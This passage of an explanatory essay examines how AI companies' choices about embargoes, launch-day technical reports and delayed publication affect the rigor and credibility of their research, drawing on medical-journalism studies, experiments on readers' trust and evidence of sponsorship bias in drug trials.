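# How publication timing and press coordination affect the rigor and credibility of industry AI research

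## How AI companies bring research to the public

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish research. Some of it appears in journals or at conferences after outside expert review. Much of it goes directly on the companies' own websites, often on the day a new model goes on sale. In both cases, the company has considerable influence over when a result comes out, who sees it early and what is released with it. Drug makers and universities have made similar choices for much longer, so much of what is known about the effects of these choices comes from medicine and science journalism.

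Choices about publication timing and press coordination can affect the research itself or only how people receive it. Rigor is how well a study's methods and reporting support its claims. Reception is how widely a result is covered, cited and believed, whether or not it is right, so even a sloppy study can be received well. Credibility is how much reason an informed outsider has to believe a result, given who produced it and what outsiders can check. A company could do rigorous research and still have little credibility if nobody else can look at the data.

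### How an embargo works

The oldest tool for coordinating science news is the embargo, an agreement that gives journalists or others early access to a result if they publish nothing before a set time. Springer Nature's *Information for press and public information officers* describes how this usually works for Nature and its sister journals. Once a journal has accepted a paper and confirmed a publication date, the press office sends a summary to registered journalists about a week before publication. The journalists also get the authors' contact details and access to the full paper on a password-protected site. The authors may talk to them only during that week. At the set time, the paper goes online and the news stories appear. No law enforces the embargo, but a journalist who publishes early can be removed from the press list.

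Under an ordinary press embargo, reporters may call other scientists before they write. The *Embargo Policy* of PLOS, a publisher of open-access journals, also lets reporters show the paper to experts in the field if the experts keep the embargo too. PLOS does not give any outlet exclusive access.

Cartwright's *Mind the hack* traces the embargo system to the 1920s, when the first dedicated science editors at newspapers and news agencies demanded advance copies of papers so that they could understand difficult material before writing about it. Publishers gave in, and by the 1950s most elite journals were sending out copies under embargo.

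Journals later put a matching restriction on scientists. In 1969 Franz Ingelfinger, editor of the New England Journal of Medicine, announced that he would consider only papers whose substance had been "neither published nor submitted elsewhere". According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Health Journalism Glossary*, "elsewhere" included the news media. Barata and Medeiros (2026) recount in *The scientific journal, beyond experts* that he had just been criticized for refusing a report that Medical World News had printed first. *The prehistory of biology preprints* describes a precedent from 1966, when editors from 13 biochemistry journals met in Vienna and agreed to refuse any paper that had already circulated in a memo exchange among biologists.

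The Ingelfinger rule kept unreviewed medical claims away from patients and protected the journal's exclusive. The rule has since loosened. Very few journals now treat a preprint, a paper posted publicly before peer review, as prior publication, according to *Ten simple rules to consider regarding preprint submission*. Springer Nature lets authors answer reporters' questions about a preprint but discourages them from seeking coverage.

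### The arguments over embargoes

When an embargo stops anyone from publishing before a set time, reporters have less reason to skim a paper for fear of being scooped. They can read it properly, call the authors and then call someone who disagrees with them. David Dickson, editor of a website on science in developing countries, argued to Cartwright that equal access matters most to reporters with few resources. In *Does science journalism falter or flourish under embargo?*, Yong thinks embargoes get more science into the news, because minor but interesting findings would otherwise lose the competition for space.

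An embargo failed in June 2000 when the website NASA Watch revealed, about a week early, that the journal Science was about to publish evidence of water on Mars. David Whitehouse of the BBC then reported that brackish water was seeping from beneath the surface, but the images showed only the remnants of spring activity, possibly two million years old. Cartwright blames the error more on the Ingelfinger rule than on haste, because Whitehouse had found the story on his own and the rule kept the scientists who could have corrected it from talking to him. That explanation seems better than blaming haste, as defenders of embargoes can do.

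The main complaint against embargoes is that they let sources set the news agenda. *Who Broke the Embargo?* (Leifert, 2002) makes this complaint based on Leifert's experience as press manager of the American Geophysical Union, which published about 50,000 pages of reviewed research a year without an embargo. Editors knew that Science and Nature would deliver stories every Thursday and Friday, so they kept space for them. They assumed these were the week's most important findings, and made them so by printing them prominently. The union's papers had to compete for space. Leifert also saw scientists cancel or decline to join press conferences because they had submitted a paper to one of the two journals or thought they might one day.

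Vincent Kiernan's *Embargoed Science* (2006), which draws on a survey of 25 American daily newspapers and interviews with reporters, argues that the embargo system encourages pack journalism and uncritical reporting. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *Embargoed Science*, Kiernan said that the steady supply of "eureka" moments draws reporters away from skeptical coverage of science as an enterprise, including its frauds. He would have preferred fewer stories about single studies.

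Yong answers that critics blame embargoes for problems that press releases cause. An exaggerated release will mislead regardless of when it goes out, and an overworked reporter will copy it with or without a deadline. Kiernan himself conceded, when pressed in a 2009 debate, that the "real problem is not the embargo" but the competitive system around it. Still, an embargo can give reporters little extra time. Journals commonly post papers for them a few days before publication, and Cutts (2026), a working freelancer, calls the turnaround times "really tight" in *What is research journal embargo?*

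The objections get much stronger when the source chooses the reporters or restricts whom they may call. In January 2016 the California Institute of Technology gave a dozen reporters early access to evidence for a ninth planet. Other reporters had to catch up on deadline, without time to digest the paper or find independent views. *How the FDA Manipulates the Media*, Charles Seife's investigation in Scientific American, describes this case but mainly covers the close-hold embargo, under which journalists may not seek outside comment until the embargo lifts.

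In January 2011, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried a close-hold embargo for new rules on medical devices. Ivan Oransky, a physician and journalist who ran the blog Embargo Watch, objected that reporters who cannot reach independent sources "become stenographers". The agency adopted a policy in June 2011 that expressly allowed outside comment, but later returned to close-hold briefings. In February 2014 it briefed selected reporters on an advertising campaign, and an internal planning document described the briefing as a chance to "shape the news stories". Almost none of the first stories included independent comment. NPR's did, but it was published hours after the others, and CNN added some to its story at midday.

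A physics case from the same year bears more directly on research. The Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics told about a dozen reporters that a team had detected gravitational waves from the early universe, but let them speak only to scientists who had already seen the papers. The signal actually came from cosmic dust. According to Scientific American, only an experimentalist was likely to spot the error, and the approved scientists included theorists but no experimentalists. Nobody can know whether reporters free to consult anyone would have found the right skeptic in time, but the restrictions made it less likely. How common such restrictions are is also unknown, since both institutions and reporters have reason to keep quiet about them. Physics Today's *Critics condemn restrictions forced on science media* (2016) recalls that Margaret Sullivan, then public editor of the New York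 Times, thought her paper should be willing to turn down stories offered on such terms.

Technology companies arrange embargoes directly with journalists, with no journal in between. Mike Ananny, who studies journalism ethics at the University of Southern California, wrote about the practice in Nieman Lab after a dispute over who had received early copies of the first decisions by Facebook's Oversight Board. He grants that embargoes can produce better-informed stories than instant reaction does, but argues that companies tend to pick a few elite journalists whom they trust or want to cultivate, and that the embargo helps the companies push their preferred storyline in the first hours.

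Ananny worries most about "access scholarship", in which companies also give academics early access to embargoed material. A professor with early access can publish a considered analysis on the day of release, but also lends some legitimacy to a system in which a private company decides who gets to be well informed. Ananny does not think access corrupts scholars, and he suggests mild remedies, such as a public list of the academics who received embargoed material or a norm of disclosing that access in anything they write.

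### Four routes to publication

Who controls the calendar depends a great deal on the route a company takes.

Outsiders control most of the timing of an embargoed journal paper. Reviewers and editors decide when the paper is ready, and the Nature journals usually confirm the date only four to seven days before publication. Authors can ask to move the date, but Springer Nature does not guarantee the change. A company that wants its paper and product to appear on the same morning may therefore have to schedule the product launch around the journal's date.

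Conference papers also go through peer review, and much of AI's reviewed literature appears this way. Organizers set the submission deadline and meeting date far in advance. Publishing in conference proceedings can rule out publishing the same work in a journal later. *Demystifying the editorial, peer-review and publishing process at Nature journals* tells authors that they may present work at conferences but may not publish it in peer-reviewed proceedings first.

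A company can post a preprint without reviewers' approval, on whatever day it chooses. *Electronic Preprints and the Ingelfinger Rule*, published by Bioethics Today, notes that computer scientists have posted papers this way for decades. That is probably why the Ingelfinger rule, under which journals reject work already published elsewhere, never had much influence on AI. The *Content Eligibility Guidelines* of EurekAlert!, a large press-release service for science reporters, allow an embargo only if a journal or the organizer of a meeting or press event has set it. A preprint alone therefore does not qualify. A company that wants early coverage of a preprint can hold such an event or write to reporters itself.

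The last route is the launch-coupled release, in which a company publishes research on the day it launches a product or model, as part of the publicity. Typically a blog post announces the model, and a technical report or system card (the developer's account of a model's capabilities, risks and tests) gives the details. The company writes these documents and decides when to release them and who is told first. It can also publish them after the launch. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’ over delayed Gemini*, reports that 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind in August 2025 of breaking its safety pledges over a late safety report on its model Gemini 2.5 Pro.

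Companies often combine these routes. A company may post a preprint on launch day and then submit the same work to a conference, so reviewers reach a decision months after the news coverage.

Companies can also delay publishing research or withhold it entirely. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had begun holding certain papers for six months and requiring several approvals before publication, according to Investing.com's summary, *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). The coverage uses "embargo" to mean this internal delay, not an agreement with journalists. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper that the aim was to protect the company's lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that some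 papers could not be published at all and that the stricter treatment applied to sensitive information about the Gemini models.

Researchers told the Financial Times that DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models, and also work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Guarding a trade secret deprives other researchers of a useful method, but holding back unflattering comparisons also distorts what readers believe about the models. These accounts come from unnamed insiders, so they cannot show how often this happened. Some delays are not self-serving, since a company may hold a result for outside review, as OpenAI did in 2026 with its proof about Yang–Mills theory, a part of mathematical physics.

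### Four ways timing could matter

The calendar below is invented, and so are the company, which goes by Tern here, and every number in it.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 60 days before launch | Tern's researchers finish two studies of its next model. In one, the model scores 90% on a chemistry test, ahead of its rivals. In the other, its accuracy halves on long problems. Managers schedule the first study for launch day and send the second to a publication review. |
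| 30 days before | Tern brings the launch forward by three weeks to beat a competitor. The researchers drop their plan to search the training data for copies of the test questions. |
| 4 days before | Tern sends the technical report to six reporters, who agree to show it to nobody. |
| Launch day | The model, the blog post, the report and six news stories appear at 9 a.m. |
| 3 days after | An outside chemist finds half the test questions, with answers, on a website that Tern used for training. |
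| 25 days after | Tern posts a corrected score of 80%, based on the other half of the questions. One of the six reporters covers it. |
| 180 days after | The study of long problems appears as a preprint. |

Losing time for checks can make research less rigorous. In the example, the dropped search would have caught the leaked questions, and without it Tern misinterpreted the report's main number. A fixed date doesn't have to cause this problem, since a team can plan its checks around one. The harm in the example came from moving the date without changing the claim.

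Choosing when to publish results can damage a company's credibility without making its studies less rigorous. Even if the chemistry study had been flawless, Tern's choice to publish it at launch and the unflattering study six months later would have given customers reading on launch day too high an opinion of the model. The rigor of both studies would be intact, but Tern's published record would be less credible because an outsider who knows that the company sorts its results this way should discount the good news. Selection within a single report, such as running ten tests and publishing only the best four, damages rigor as well.

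Unequal early access mainly affects how research is received. Six reporters had four days of early access to the report and the chemist had none, so the first stories included no informed doubts. Under ordinary embargo terms, one of the reporters could have sent the report to a chemist, and Tern might have learned about the leaked questions before launch. Early access on terms like these can also improve the research itself.

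The first news story about a finding has a lasting effect only on how the finding is received, and some figures on this come from medicine. In *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers*, Dumas-Mallet, Smith and colleagues (2017) searched for newspaper coverage of 4,723 studies that linked a disease to a risk factor or biological marker. They compared each covered study with a later meta-analysis, which pools the studies on a question. Newspapers had covered 156 of the studies, and the meta-analyses confirmed 76 of those. Of the 53 covered studies that were the first on their question, only 18 were confirmed. Newspapers had published 234 articles about the other 35. Only four articles reported a later null result and mentioned that it refuted the earlier claim.

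AI may differ from biomedical research because AI researchers argue over new results in public within hours. A specialist would probably hear about Tern's corrected score, but customers and legislators who read the launch-day story might not. Dumas-Mallet and colleagues deliberately excluded trials of treatments, where companies have a stake in the coverage, so the imbalance they measured did not depend on companies publicizing their own products. Reporters still preferred new and positive findings, and newspapers covered none of the 174 initial studies that found no effect. A company that chooses its launch date, headline result and first readers is working with a press that already favors such findings.

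## Experiments on press releases, news coverage and readers' trust

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues at Cardiff University checked whether overstatements in news stories had started in the press releases. They collected 462 releases on health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the journal papers behind the releases and 668 related news stories.

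The researchers counted a press release or news story as exaggerated if it went further than the paper it described. It could give more direct advice than the paper did, present a correlation as a cause, or describe a study of animals, cells or simulations as if it were about people. The researchers rated causal claims on a seven-step scale. If a paper reported that drinking wine "is associated with" cancer, a release saying that wine "might increase" the risk would rank higher on the scale, and one saying that wine "increases" the risk would rank at the top.

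This method misses any exaggeration in the paper itself, since a release that repeats an unjustified claim from its paper counts as accurate. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) estimated that 40% of 168 papers with only correlational data already made causal claims. The Cardiff figures are therefore probably too low.

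### Where exaggeration enters the news

The group repeated the analysis on two more sets of releases. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) analyzed 534 releases from journals including The Lancet, the BMJ, Science and Nature. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) covered 348 releases from the same 20 universities, from 2014 and 2015. The last column of the table gives the share of releases that led to at least one news story.

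| Releases | Kind of claim | Releases with exaggeration | News exaggerated when the release was / was not | Any coverage when the release was exaggerated / was not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities, 2011 | Advice | 40% | 58% / 17% | 59% / 52% |
| | Cause | 33% | 81% / 18% | 57% / 50% |
| | Animals to humans | 36% | 86% / 10% | 50% / 43% |
| Journals, 2011 | Advice | 23% | 46% / 25% | 34% / 53% |
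| | Cause | 21% | 80% / 26% | 66% / 49% |
| Universities, 2014–15 | Advice | 51% | 49% / 60% | 57% / 45% |
| | Cause | 27% | 82% / 16% | 57% / 56% |
| | Animals to humans | 21% | 72% / 9% | 44% / 35% |

In all three samples, about four in five stories overstated causal claims when the press release had done so, compared with roughly one in five when it had not. The result for advice did not hold up. Bratton and colleagues think this was partly because of how they defined exaggerated advice, since press officers often add sensible advice that the paper had no reason to include. For example, a release about the possible benefits of chocolate might tell readers not to eat too much of it, and the coders would have to count that as exaggeration.

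The releases most likely caused the errors in the news, since reporters rely heavily on releases and many of the stories copied quotes from them. This isn't proven, because a reporter who never opened the release could make the same mistake if the paper was easy to misread. Sumner and colleagues also hold scientists partly responsible. Researchers approve most university releases before they go out, and in a small survey a surprising number admitted that their own releases had been exaggerated.

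The group also expected exaggerated releases to win more coverage, but found no good evidence that they did. In seven of the eight comparisons in the table, exaggerated releases got slightly more coverage, though none of those seven differences was statistically significant. For causal claims in the first study, the true difference could plausibly have been anywhere from 9 points less coverage to 22 points more. Bratton and colleagues also describe a Dutch study of 129 university releases in which exaggerated ones were 1.5 times as likely to make the news. A modest benefit from exaggeration is still possible, but a large one looks unlikely.

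### A trial of more careful press releases

To go beyond correlational evidence, the Cardiff group ran a randomized trial, reported in *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019). Nine British press offices at journals, universities and funders sent in their health releases just before issuing them, and the researchers randomly assigned 312 releases to four groups. For the first group, they suggested rewording the headline and main claims to match the evidence, with "may" or "linked to" for correlations and direct causal language for experiments. For the second, they suggested adding a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. The third group got both suggestions, and a control group got a trivial change of wording, such as "drink" for "beverage". The offices could accept, edit or reject any suggestion.

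The team then coded 2,257 news stories without knowing which group each release belonged to. They compared the groups as assigned, whether or not the offices had adopted the suggestions. In a separate analysis, they ignored assignment and compared releases by what they contained when journalists received them.

| What the news story did | By assignment: suggestion / no suggestion | By actual content: release did this / did not |
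|---|---|---|
| Headline matched the evidence | 56% / 52% | 60% / 32% |
| Main claim matched the evidence | 62% / 60% | 67% / 39% |
| Stated whether the study could show cause | 15% / 10% | 20% / under 1% |

The suggestions made little difference when press releases were compared by the group they were assigned to, and only the difference in headlines was statistically significant. But careful wording seems to have mattered a great deal when the releases were compared by what they actually said.

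The two analyses differ mainly because the groups ended up with very similar releases. In the groups that got wording suggestions, 76% of headlines matched the evidence, compared with 70% in the groups that did not. Many drafts were already careful before the researchers saw them. Over 30% of the drafts sent in for the trial had explicit caveats about cause, compared with under 10% of the offices' releases on observational studies in 2014 and 2015. The offices also turned down many suggestions, including 59% of those for headlines.

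A rough calculation shows how much this would dilute the effect. If a careful headline on a release raises the chance of a careful news headline by 28 points, as the second analysis suggests, a 6-point gap between the groups' releases would produce a gap of only about 2 points in the news. The trial found a gap of 4. The same calculation gives an expected gap of 2 or 3 points for main claims, where the trial found 2, and 4 or 5 points for statements about cause, where it found 5. The weak result by assignment is therefore about what one would expect if the strong result by content were true.

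The same pattern might also appear if the effect were smaller, because the trial could not measure such small gaps precisely. The analysis by content does not compare randomized groups, and an office that writes careful releases may also deal with more careful reporters. The one significant result by assignment is a little shaky too, because it came almost entirely from the group that got both suggestions. In that group, 62% of news headlines matched the evidence, compared with 49% to 52% in the other three groups, and the trial was too small to determine why.

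Suggesting more careful claims did not reduce news coverage, which should reassure people who write press releases. In both assigned groups, with and without the researchers' suggestions, 55% of releases made the news. Releases that included a caveat about cause got more coverage than those that did not (66% against 52%), but press offices may add such caveats mostly to studies they expect to be popular.

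Press offices can apparently also change their habits without a trial. Bratton and colleagues found causal overstatement in 28% of relevant releases in the first half of 2014 and 13% in the first half of 2015, just after the first Cardiff paper appeared. The paper may have contributed to the drop, but the rate in 2011, on a similar measure, was 19%, so the 2014 rate may simply have been unusually high.

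### Outside experts in news stories

A reporter can also catch an exaggeration by calling someone who did not work on the study. In *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news*, Bossema, Burger and colleagues (2019) combined the 2011 British stories with 185 Dutch ones and found that only about 7% quoted an independent expert who was not already in the release. Of the 46 stories with such a quote that the researchers could code, 6 (13%) exaggerated the causal claim, compared with 28% of the 612 without one.

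Six stories is a small sample, and reporters with time to call an outsider probably also have time to read the paper, which could explain the fewer errors. Still, extra effort alone did not seem to help, since stories with any new quote, usually from the study's own authors, contained exaggeration as often as stories without one. A close-hold embargo therefore looks worse than an ordinary one, because it forbids outside comment, the kind of reporting associated with fewer errors, and leaves the kind that made no difference.

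Readers' trust also seems to depend on who points out a study's limits. Bossema and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with news about cancer research, in which readers trusted both the scientists and the journalist more when the scientists themselves pointed out the limits than when an unaffiliated expert did. A company may therefore earn more trust in its research by publishing the caveats itself than by waiting for a critic to find them.

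### What the 1978 newspaper strike showed

Newspaper coverage may also lead scientists to cite a paper more. Papers that newspapers cover do collect more citations, but that may be because reporters are good at picking important papers. David Phillips, a sociologist at the University of California, San Diego, found a way to separate the two explanations.

Phillips and his colleagues took papers that the New England Journal of Medicine published in 1979 and compared those the New York Times had covered to others of the same type in the same issue. UCSD's press release on the study (1991) reports that the covered papers received 73% more citations in the first year after publication. They also received more citations in each of the ten years that Phillips examined.

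Phillips then examined a strike between August and November 1978, when Times staff produced a reduced edition for the record but the newspaper did not sell it to the public. The edition still included stories about the medical papers that staff thought worth covering. If covered papers were cited more only because reporters chose better papers, the ones chosen during the strike should also have received extra citations. Phillips concluded that they did not, and that publicity itself had produced the extra citations.

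It is a clever design, because the selection continued while the publicity stopped. But a three-month strike provides only a small number of papers, and the study covers one newspaper and one journal in a period when researchers had few other ways to hear about new work. Today they can find papers through preprint servers and social media, so a newspaper story may add less. "Disproves", the word UCSD's release uses of the rival explanation, is a bit strong. (The release was itself under embargo until the evening before publication.)

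If the effect holds even in part, citation counts are a poor way to check whether a well-publicized paper deserved its publicity. A company that gets wide coverage for a technical report may later cite the report's citation count as evidence of quality, even though some of those citations came from the coverage.

### Whether readers discount company research, and whether they should

The next group of experiments tests whether expert readers rate research lower when a company paid for it. In the best known, published in 2012, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues gave 269 American internists short abstracts describing trials of three invented drugs, and varied both the rigor of the trial and its funding. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, each abstract either gave no funding source, named the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), or named a drug company with financial ties to the lead author.

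The doctors could tell which trials were more rigorous and trusted them more. But they judged company-funded trials to be less rigorous than equally good trials with other funding or none stated, had less confidence in them, and were less willing to prescribe the drugs they tested. They responded most favorably to trials funded by the NIH.

Two later experiments did not find this effect. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues, 2014) measured 354 French general practitioners' confidence in real abstracts of company-funded trials, with the drug names removed. Some versions disclosed the funding, some also disclosed the authors' financial interests, and some disclosed neither. On a 0-to-10 scale, average confidence differed by less than a point between any two versions, and none of the differences was statistically significant.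 *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues, 2019) measured how credible 395 Dutch psychiatrists found an abstract about an invented antipsychotic. The average score was 4.64 out of 10 when the abstract disclosed company funding and 4.76 when it did not.

The difference may come from what the participants knew. *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post on NEJM's blog, reports that Kesselheim's doctors knew the study was about funding disclosure. Each of them also saw three abstracts with different funders, which makes the contrast hard to miss. The French and Dutch doctors saw one abstract each and did not know what the researchers were testing. Doctors may therefore discount company research when something draws their attention to the funding and forget to do so otherwise. The Dutch psychiatrists gave an average of 8 out of 10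 to the statement that a drug company can influence a study's results, but this opinion had no visible effect on their ratings of the abstract. However, the French study could reliably detect only a large effect, so a small discount could have gone undetected.

The psychiatrists rated the abstract as less credible when it reported that the new drug did better than the existing one (4.29) than when it reported that the drug did no better (5.10), regardless of who had funded the study.

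Kesselheim and his colleagues worried that doctors were dismissing good evidence. The Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health law center at Harvard, quotes their view that "methodologic rigor", not funding disclosure, should be a primary determinant of a trial's credibility. Jeffrey Drazen, then the journal's editor, argued in an accompanying editorial that doctors should judge trials by the quality of the information in the full report.

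The blog post defends the doctors for discounting company research. A company makes many decisions that don't appear in an abstract, or even in an eight-page article. It can compare its drug with a weak alternative, replace the outcome it planned to measure with one that looks better, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. A published trial may be randomized, blinded and large, and still mislead. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* mostly agrees that some discount is rational if these problems are more common in company research, but points out that a list of scandals doesn't show how large the discount should be.

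A favorable result from a company that publishes selectively is still evidence, but it is weaker evidence than the same result from a lab that publishes everything. Suppose that a new method has a 50% chance of working, and that a study will find a benefit 80% of the time if the method works and 5% of the time if it doesn't. If a lab that publishes everything runs one study and gets a favorable result, the chance that the method works rises to 94%. If a company runs four such studies and publishes one favorable result if it gets any, the chance given that result is about 84%. With ten studies, it is about 71%.

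The published study is equally rigorous in all three cases, so judging the report on its quality, as Drazen advises, would miss the difference. But even the result from the company that ran ten studies is a good reason for readers to raise their estimate from 50%, and ignoring it would leave them about as far off as taking it at face value. If the company had registered its studies in advance and published them all, readers would have no reason to discount its result for selection. Readers usually don't know how many studies a company ran, though, and then a moderate discount seems right to me.

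### What is known about AI news

No one appears to have repeated the Cardiff analysis on AI companies' announcements or randomized their wording. Repeating the analysis would also be harder, because the Cardiff group could compare press releases with peer-reviewed papers, but in a launch-coupled release the company writes both the blog post and the technical report. The blog post could match the report even if both overstated the result.

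Researchers have instead studied what AI news contains and whom it quotes. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* describes a 2018 analysis of eight months of reporting in six British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles focused on industry products, announcements and initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities, according to the institute's later review, *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*.

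A more recent count had a similar result. In Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, the New Protagonist Network found that 67% of the people quoted in a sample of New York Times articles on AI from January through March 2024 worked in the commercial technology industry, while 6% worked for civil society organizations. The sample covers one newspaper over three months, and some stories about companies ought to quote people who work at them.

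Studies of tone give a more favorable picture of the press. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) analyzed three leading American dailies and found their coverage generally cautious and more concerned with present uses than with speculative futures. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers from 2020 to 2023 that also found more critical reporting than people had assumed. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) used a language model to classify the tone of stories, and its subtitle refers to a "cautionary bias" in North American news.

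These findings are consistent with the counts of sources, since a story can be pessimistic about AI and still depend entirely on what a company told the reporter. Vicsek and colleagues did find that stories were more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. This resembles the Cardiff and Leiden result on outside experts and has the same weakness, because a routine product story may be positive for one reason and thinly sourced for another.

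A lack of follow-up may be a bigger problem than tone. In the Straight Arrow News article *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*, Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, said reporters rarely return to ask whether a product worked or was adopted. Felix Simon of the Oxford Internet Institute said in the same article that reporters tend to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny. These are informed impressions, and nobody seems to have measured how often reporters return to a launch-day claim about AI.

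There is even less evidence on trust. An AI version of Kesselheim's experiment would be cheap to run. Researchers could show machine-learning specialists or legislative staff the same abstract, with a company's name on some copies and a university's on others, and conceal the purpose. Without such a study, no one can say whether readers of company AI research discount it too much, too little or not at all. Doctors' reactions are a doubtful guide to how these readers respond, because doctors have lived through decades of drug scandals and many have been trained to read trials.

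### The dispute over safety warnings as marketing

AI companies also publish research on the dangers of their own products. Critics have long argued that this is a form of advertising, because a warning that a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack implies that the model is capable. Alarming claims also attract reporters. Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic told Straight Arrow News that AI had drawn so much coverage partly because prominent people in the industry said their product would put most people out of work. Some critics add that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from present harms and encourages rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

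The usual example is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company held back the full version because of the risk of misuse, and that decision became a large part of the news coverage. OpenAI released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Critics took this as confirmation that the claim of danger had been made for publicity. Defenders could answer that OpenAI did not know in February whether the model would be misused, and delayed the full release to find out.

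Defenders also point out that warnings are an unusual way to sell a product, since they can frighten customers, invite regulation and supply evidence for lawsuits. Most industries with a dangerous product have preferred to play the danger down. Many academics with nothing to sell give similar warnings, and a warning that is good for business can still be true.

The last point seems to me the strongest, because it separates the company's motive from the accuracy of its claim. There is also little evidence about the motive. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, by the media-monitoring firm Carma, covers 12,000 articles from 500 outlets in 2025. Anthropic presents itself as the safety-first company, but it received 4% of company-level AI coverage, compared with 22% for OpenAI, and its coverage was not much more favorable than that of other major developers. If Anthropic's warnings were meant to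 win over the press, they had not done so by then. They could still have helped with investors, recruits or business customers, whom the study did not cover.

The Dutch psychiatrists found disappointing results easier to believe, presumably because nobody gains by inventing them. A company's report that its own model is dangerous can benefit from the same instinct, but critics say it shouldn't, because the company does gain. Whatever the company's motives, readers have some reason to believe the warning if the company publishes its test methods, lets an outside evaluator repeat the tests or delays a profitable release. A warning published on launch day with no data and no effect on the launch deserves about as much trust as the benchmark scores published with it.

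## Industry-sponsored drug trials: results, timing and publicity

Readers are right to discount company-funded research only if it favors the company more often than it should. Drug trials are the best place to check, because researchers have been comparing them by funder since the 1980s. They found that studies paid for by a product's maker tend to favor the product, a pattern they call sponsorship bias.

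Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, has combined these comparisons in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. The latest version, from 2017, draws on 75 papers about drugs and medical devices. Those papers compare more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

Industry-sponsored trials were 1.27 times as likely as other trials to find that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 other trials found that the product worked, the first ratio implies that about 64 of every 100 industry-sponsored trials would too, with a margin of error from about 59 to 69. The actual rate among other trials varies by field, but at whatever level it sits, about a fifth of the favorable industry-sponsored results (14 of the 64 here)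 would disappear if industry-sponsored trials succeeded only as often as other trials. Those extra successes are not necessarily false, since companies may simply test better drugs.

### What quality checks miss

The Cochrane reviewers found little sign that companies run sloppier trials. Company trials were about as good as others at assigning patients randomly, hiding the next assignment from the staff who enrolled them, keeping track of dropouts and reporting the outcomes they had planned to report. They were better at blinding, which means keeping patients and researchers from knowing who received which treatment. Cochrane concluded that standard assessments of a trial's risk of bias cannot explain the gap.

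Researchers can run a trial well and still choose an easy question. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* (Akl and Khamis, 2019) cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, another drug from the same company or a different dose of the same drug. Regulators often want placebo trials, so running them is not suspicious. But these comparisons do little to help a doctor choose between two companies' drugs.

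The choice of patients can matter as much as the choice of comparator. In 1996 an independent review of existing trials concluded that St. John's wort, an herbal remedy, relieved mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, later ran a trial in patients with major depression and concluded that the herb did not work. Critics replied that hardly anyone had expected it to work in patients that ill. Both conclusions could be correct, and a checklist of trial quality would not show that Pfizer's trial addressed a different question from the review.

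Some of the gap also comes from how authors describe their results. Cochrane found that the conclusions of company trials matched their results 0.83 times as often as those of other trials. If 90 of 100 other trials drew conclusions that fit their data, only about 75 of 100 company trials would. Readers can catch the mismatch by reading the results section, but many stop at the abstract.

Two other explanations are harder to check from a published paper. A company may pay mainly for trials it expects to succeed, which would raise its success rate without biasing any single result. Or it may leave its failed trials unpublished, which no rating of the published trials can detect.

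### The same drugs under different funders

Comparing company trials of one drug with independent trials of another cannot separate these explanations. Tamar Oostrom, an economist at Ohio State University, avoided much of this problem in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024) by comparing trials that tested the same pair of treatments but had different funders. The study used 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, all randomized and double-blind.

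One pair was the antidepressant paroxetine and a placebo. The table shows the average share of patients who responded to treatment, which usually meant that their depression score fell by at least half.

| Who paid | Responded to paroxetine | Responded to placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paroxetine's maker | 47% | 31% | 16 points |
| Others | 25% | 23% | 2 points |

Patients in the company's trials did better on both treatments, perhaps because the trials enrolled different people. Oostrom therefore compared the two differences and got a sponsorship effect of 14 points for this pair. Across all the pairs, a drug's average advantage over the weakest treatment in its trial was 0.35 standard deviations (a unit that makes different symptom scales comparable). Sponsorship by the drug's maker added 0.17, about half of that average.

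Both drugs stay the same in each comparison, so neither a weak comparator nor a company's habit of backing better drugs can produce this effect. Oostrom found that companies also choose weak comparators and back better drugs, which probably widens the gap in reviews like Cochrane's. Her method still assumes that company and independent trials were otherwise fair tests of the same drugs. She checked dosage, trial length, number of patients, age, sex, severity of illness and dropout rates, and estimated that differences in them explained only 4% of the effect. However, the margin of error on that estimate runs up to 45%, and she could not check features such as how closely staff monitored the patients.

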